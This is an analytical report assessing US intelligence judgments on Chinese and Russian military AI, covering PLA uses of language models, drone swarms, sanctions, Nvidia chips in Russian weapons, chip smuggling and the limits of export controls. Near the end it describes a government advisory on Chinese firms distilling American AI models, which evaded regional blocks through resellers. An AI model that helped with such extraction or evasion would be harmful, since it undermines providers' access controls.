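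The next year's edition, published in March 2026, gave AI its own section. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 aim, this time without a probability word. It pointed to China's talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. Defense One noted that AI was far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 editions. Yet the AI section does not mention the PLA, and it lists military uses such as targeting, weapons design and uncrewed vehicles without tying any of them to China.

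The Pentagon gave the fullest account in a report released on 23 December 2025. It wrote that China kept investing in military AI throughout 2024 for uncrewed systems, surveillance, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. It found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones that year. It listed three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda to its audience.

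According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the previous edition linked generative AI to Chinese military researchers' complaints that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing content for foreigners. Language models could do some of that work, and because they would only be producing text and pictures, the PLA could start using them without changing any weapons. This makes propaganda a more plausible early use than command, where a wrong answer could lead to the loss of a ship.

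The Pentagon says civilian progress in AI might reach the armed forces through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between the two sectors. In AI, the policy works through conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. The Pentagon concluded that these give the PLA an "opportunity" to use private companies' breakthroughs. In that passage, it does not say that the PLA has used them or name any military system built on a language model. The report mostly covers 2024, and no newer edition appears to be out as of early December 2026.

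The Pentagon's document would have been the most useful of these for testing the DIA's sentence, because it distinguishes between investment, experiments and unfinished doctrine. It supports the word "striving" well, but offers much less support for "disruptive", which the DIA did not define. A disruptive weapon would presumably have to change how an opponent has to fight.

### Ahead in swarms, behind overall

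The case that China leads the United States is strongest for drone swarms. An analyst based in Taiwan told Defense News that China may have surpassed the United States in AI for swarms. The televised tests support this view, and China's factories could probably build the drones in large numbers. But public evidence doesn't allow a proper comparison, because Chinese broadcasts show only successes and the best American results may be secret.

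Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects progress beyond swarms. He told Defense News that AI could help the PLA manage complex operations in orbit and plan cyberattacks on infrastructure. He pointed out that the United States and Israel have used AI in the Iran war to identify targets and plan missions, and saw "no reason" why the PLA would not learn from that. Davis is describing what China could do, and the two countries he cited already had large air forces with recent combat experience before they added AI.

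Other analysts describe a more selective effort. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a postdoctoral teaching fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Defense News that China takes a "cautious official posture" toward military AI, even though intelligentized warfare has been in its defense white papers since 2019. Yi said published academic research is "frank" that China cannot yet catch up with the United States in military AI as a whole. These admissions deserve some weight because China's state media usually advertise progress, although researchers who want more funding have a reason to emphasize a gap.

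Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees the PLA's priorities as adding AI to computer networks, gathering data and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. He said PLA leaders particularly value AI for making decisions because most of their people have no battlefield experience.

Yi and the Taiwan-based analyst could both be right, since a country can lead in one kind of weapon and trail overall. The disagreement over whether AI can make up for a lack of combat experience, as Bresnick says PLA leaders hope, is harder to resolve. A program that advises commanders needs examples of how enemies behave and how plans go wrong. The PLA can take these from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars, but it can't check them against a war of its own.

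China is trying to learn from the war in Ukraine. Its effort is the most systematic of any outside power but is limited by studying "a war it is not fighting", according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026). China may also be learning more directly from Russian forces. PLA soldiers reportedly trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd, used by an army that has fought extensively in Ukraine. This report is plausible but third-hand, since the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) takes it from The Economist, which relied on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence reports.

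### Purges and party control

Xi has been removing senior officers while demanding faster modernization. Adams recounted that China's defense ministry announced the removal of nine military leaders in October 2025, including He Weidong, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Adams judged that Xi "probably" regards corruption as the greatest threat to the party's control of the armed forces, and as damaging to their readiness and morale. If so, Xi sees the purges as part of modernization. At the July 2026 session he called for both, and told the Politburo that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

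Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, are more worried about the loss of so many operational commanders. They interviewed people from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who had dealt directly with the PLA, and concluded that the loss would probably hurt its performance in combat. They wrote that it is unclear whether the replacements are good at fighting or merely loyal. They deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance work that focuses on China's strengths, and they accept that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

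None of these sources shows that the purges have delayed a particular AI project. The corruption itself is more likely to affect AI work. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons, false training certificates and falsified reports of unit performance. AI developers would need accurate records of these things to train their software and to find out whether it helps. Removing the officers who faked the records might eventually make new records more reliable, but it does not correct the old data.

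Party control may matter more for AI than the purges do. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues expect this arrangement to limit initiative and quick reactions in wartime. Some Chinese officers seem to share the concern. Writers in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, have argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and cited Delta, Ukraine's digital system for sharing a picture of the battlefield among units. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves. If a lieutenant who sees a target has to wait for permission, China could buy or copy all of such a system and still gain little from it.

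Jones and colleagues also think the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and striking targets that were not in the original plan. Kruse said states were developing AI partly to speed up targeting. Both judgments can be true, since a military can be developing a tool for a skill it still lacks. The interviews also don't establish how good the PLA's software is, because foreign pilots and sailors meet Chinese forces in peacetime, when they would have little chance to see it select a target.

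## Sanctions and chip controls as a brake on Russia and China

In 2025 Kruse judged that sanctions and export controls were "constraining" Russia's progress in advanced military technology and "slowing" China's efforts to make its own high-end chips. Properly testing these causal claims would require comparing each country's progress with what it would have achieved without the restrictions, which nobody can observe. But trade records, prices and captured weapons can show how much difficulty the restrictions create.

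The table compares Kruse's wording with that of Adams, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, the 2026 statement.

| Subject | 2025 assessment | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What holds back Russian military technology | Sanctions and export controls "are constraining its progress" | The war "has slowed research and development for some emerging technologies" |
| Russia's chips | Russia lags "significantly" and uses "circuitous and more costly methods" | Almost unchanged |
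| Chinese help for Russia, in the passage on cooperation between adversaries | China avoids "overtly providing materiel" | Chinese defense firms "have provided crucial dual-use components" |
| China's chips | Export controls "are slowing its efforts" | Unchanged |
| Reliance on foreign technology | Competitors are "working diligently to reduce" it | Adversaries "are reducing" it |

### One computer or many thousands of chips

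A drone that recognizes targets needs one small computer. The one Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is smaller than a bank card. At an assumed price of $500 each, $1 million would buy 2,000, enough for roughly six to nine weeks of Russia's V2U drone test launches in 2025, at 30 to 50 a day.

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of much more powerful chips, which usually sit together in a data center because they constantly exchange results. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that journalists have traced $108 million of Nvidia goods to Russia since the 2022 invasion. If Russia had spent all of that on top training chips at $30,000 each, it would have 3,600. The largest training clusters have more than 100,000. Smuggling chips in small quantities could supply a drone workshop, but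 not a laboratory of that size.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

On 12 August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, a sensible caution because the module can run many kinds of software. The service listed 35 newly identified components from several weapons, including a Chinese Honpho camera from the jet-powered Geran-4 drone.

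The V2U also carries a Jetson Orin, along with a Japanese image sensor from Sony. Most of its other parts, including the engine, power supply and optics, are Chinese despite their Russian labels, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. In November, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) counted nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in Ukraine's public database. They covered seven types of weapon, including the Lancet. The count gives some idea of how widely Russia uses Nvidia parts, but not how many it has.

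Russia has replaced some foreign parts with its own. Ukrainian specialists examined an almost intact Geran-5 K5-K, a new drone fast enough to count as a small cruise missile. They found 93 foreign-made electronic components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* (2026), but the navigation antenna was a Russian-made copy of a model from the Chinese company Harxon.

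Ukrainian intelligence concludes that Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech components. That conclusion supports the service's case for tighter sanctions, and a foreign part shows only that importing it was easier than making it. But a country with a strong chip industry would have little reason to put a computer made for students and startups in a new cruise missile, so the foreign parts support the DIA's judgment that Russia lags in microelectronics.

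### How the parts reach Russia, and at what price

Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, traced the Nvidia goods through customs data. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reports in *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* that more than 300 companies supplied them, from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most of the components were already under US or EU sanctions when they were exported, and some shipments came directly from European countries.

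The United States or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the suppliers. But Morales reports that most of the 300 companies exported Nvidia products to Russia only once. On average, each supplied about $360,000 worth. Blacklisting a company after its only shipment may deter others, but it does not recover the goods, and a new company can make the next delivery.

The total covers Nvidia products in general, and UNN says that only some of them could be used to make missiles and drones, so the total doesn't measure spending on weapons. The customs data also don't show which shipment, if any, supplied the module in a particular missile.

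There is some direct evidence that sanctions reduce trade. Kharon's *Russian drone update* reports that the recorded trade of SMT-Aylogik, a Russian importer of drone parts, fell after the United States sanctioned it in 2023. The company kept buying through a smaller group of Asian partners. This is the pattern Kruse described, but this is only one company, and some of its trade may have moved out of the records.

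Smuggling routes also change as enforcement improves. Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions expert, told DW that indirect deliveries of German parts through countries such as Turkey had fallen since 2022. He said criminals were increasingly using dummy companies inside Germany to buy from manufacturers instead.

UNITED24 Media's *Chinese firm smuggles military drone components to Russia as tractor parts* reports that investigators approached Chinese suppliers and found that NavX, a seller they linked to Harxon, charged €7,480 for an eight-channel antenna and €14,750 for a sixteen-channel one. Antennas from downed Shahed drones carried stickers that falsely described them as agricultural equipment to get them past Chinese customs. In August and September 2024, a company in Alabuga, home to a large Russian drone factory, imported more than €925,000 worth of Harxon antennas, enough to buy about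 60 of the larger model or 120 of the smaller one at NavX's prices.

Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026) describes how investigators ordered 500 spools of optical fiber for attack drones, along with AI modules that can track vehicles and infantry, from Zion Communication, a company in Hangzhou. The deal was worth over $700,000, but the fiber alone comes to $695,000 at the average price given, so the modules were probably a small part of the bill. The company issued an invoice to a Russian entity in Vladivostok and named Citibank North America as the intermediary bank. The order shows that the company was willing to sell, but not that it regularly supplied Russia, and official Russian customs data show few shipments from it.

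The evidence therefore supports Kruse's word "circuitous" well. "More costly" is very plausible, because intermediaries charge for their services, but none of these figures comes with an unsanctioned buyer's price for comparison. The extra cost would also matter more for some weapons than others. Paying $1,000 instead of $500 for a computer would be a real burden on a cheap drone that Russia wants in large numbers, but would hardly matter for a cruise missile.

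### Nvidia's response

Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in 2022. The model of Jetson Orin in the missile came out a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so it cannot have been left over from those sales. Nvidia said that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels" and that it could not track products after selling them. It promised "appropriate action" against any customer found violating US export controls.

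Nvidia had given a similar answer about an earlier find, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone powered by Nvidia*. It said the modules were consumer products, not designed for military use, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke the rules. It can do so only if it can identify the distributor. Yle asked how Nvidia checks who ends up with its products, which US law requires it to do, but UNN reports that Nvidia did not respond to the interview request.

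### A self-targeting drone from a weak AI industry

In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia did well in military AI by concentrating on narrow uses. Dubow considers Russia a laggard in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but a leader in applying machine learning to war. Frontier models and narrow military software need very different resources. Software that recognizes a fuel tank can be small enough to run on one Nvidia Jetson, and it doesn't need to be able to write essays or code.

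This explains how Russia, with so few advanced chips, could field the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It is weaker evidence that Russia leads, because Ukraine was testing systems that same summer that select targets independently, and an army that accepts more risk to civilians can field an unreliable system sooner.

Dubow attributes much of Russia's general weakness in AI to its foreign policy. The seizure of Crimea in 2014 isolated Russian academics just as the field was taking off, and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine drove skilled technology workers abroad. Unrestricted access to chips would solve neither problem. On this account, Kruse's sentence overstated the role of sanctions and export controls in holding Russia back.

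Adams seems to have moved in this direction. The 2026 sentence on Russian military technology attributes slower research to the war and does not mention sanctions. It also describes the war as an opportunity for Russia to "explore AI for military systems". Adams still cited sanctions in the passage on chips, and wrote elsewhere that they were making Russia more dependent on China for technology. Adams does not say in the statement whether the DIA now thinks sanctions matter less. The effects of the war and the sanctions are hard to separate, since the war is the reason for most of the sanctions.

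"Constraining" is a reasonable description for drones if it means that Russia pays more, depends on Chinese suppliers and can't be sure of the next delivery, but it is too strong if it means that Russia could not get what it needed. The word fits frontier models better, though chips are only one of the things Russia lacks.

### China's own chips

The United States has broadly restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, since October 2022. Kruse wrote that China was getting around the limits on equipment with "less efficient techniques with legacy equipment". This probably refers to multiple patterning, in which a factory without the newest machines prints very fine circuits by splitting the pattern of one layer into several exposures. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, so the factory makes fewer usable chips at a higher cost. SMIC,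 China's largest chipmaker, used older machines to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023.

The method shows how controls could slow China without stopping it, but the DIA published nothing to show by how much. Neither the 2025 assessment nor the 2026 statement gives a figure for Chinese chip production in its technology chapter. Adams added that China had promised "extraordinary measures" in 2025 to make its supply chains independent, but that promise doesn't show what China achieved. The DIA does claim some progress by changing its wording from "working diligently to reduce" foreign dependence to "are reducing" it, but again gives no number.

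China can also respond to the controls in ways that hurt the United States. Adams wrote that in 2025 China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, almost all of which it processes, though it later paused some of these rules. It also began lawsuits and security investigations against American chip companies that supply the US defense industry.

### Smuggling and rented computers

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (quoted in part in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied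 with export controls and blamed a long supply chain, saying the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments, which often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before installation. He told senators Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

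Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Huang is not neutral, since his company profits from the sales and he had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That makes his admission of smuggling more credible than his assurances about Nvidia's conduct. But the admission does not establish how many chips reached China, so it cannot show how much smuggling has weakened the controls.

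The case also shows that large orders can be hard to police. Computers for a data center are bulky and expensive, and Nvidia knew who had bought these, but it could not confirm where they all were.

Chinese developers may not need to import the chips. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that they were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Remote access would suit a company training a commercial model better than it would suit the PLA, which would have to trust foreign data centers with military secrets. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports.

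### Copying models through their outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. A developer that does it with a competitor's model gets some of the benefit of the competitor's expensive research without any chips crossing a border.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, meaning that they used the models' outputs to train their own. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from American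 models since at least late 2024. The companies got around regional blocks by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies judged that China's government was likely aware.

They called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI strategy and said it significantly shortened development. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion copied tokens could not replace that training. They could still help a great deal later, when developers teach a model to reason or write software, because a small number of good examples can be valuable at that stage. Distillation therefore reduces the computing a company needs for research, but the company must still obtain the chips to train its own model.

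Some of the advisory's dates also don't fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but they could not have contributed to the original R1. This discrepancy does not disprove the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

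The PLA could benefit indirectly from whatever DeepSeek gains through distillation, because PLA units have sought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls are more likely to delay China's best new models than to keep the PLA from using the ones it already has.
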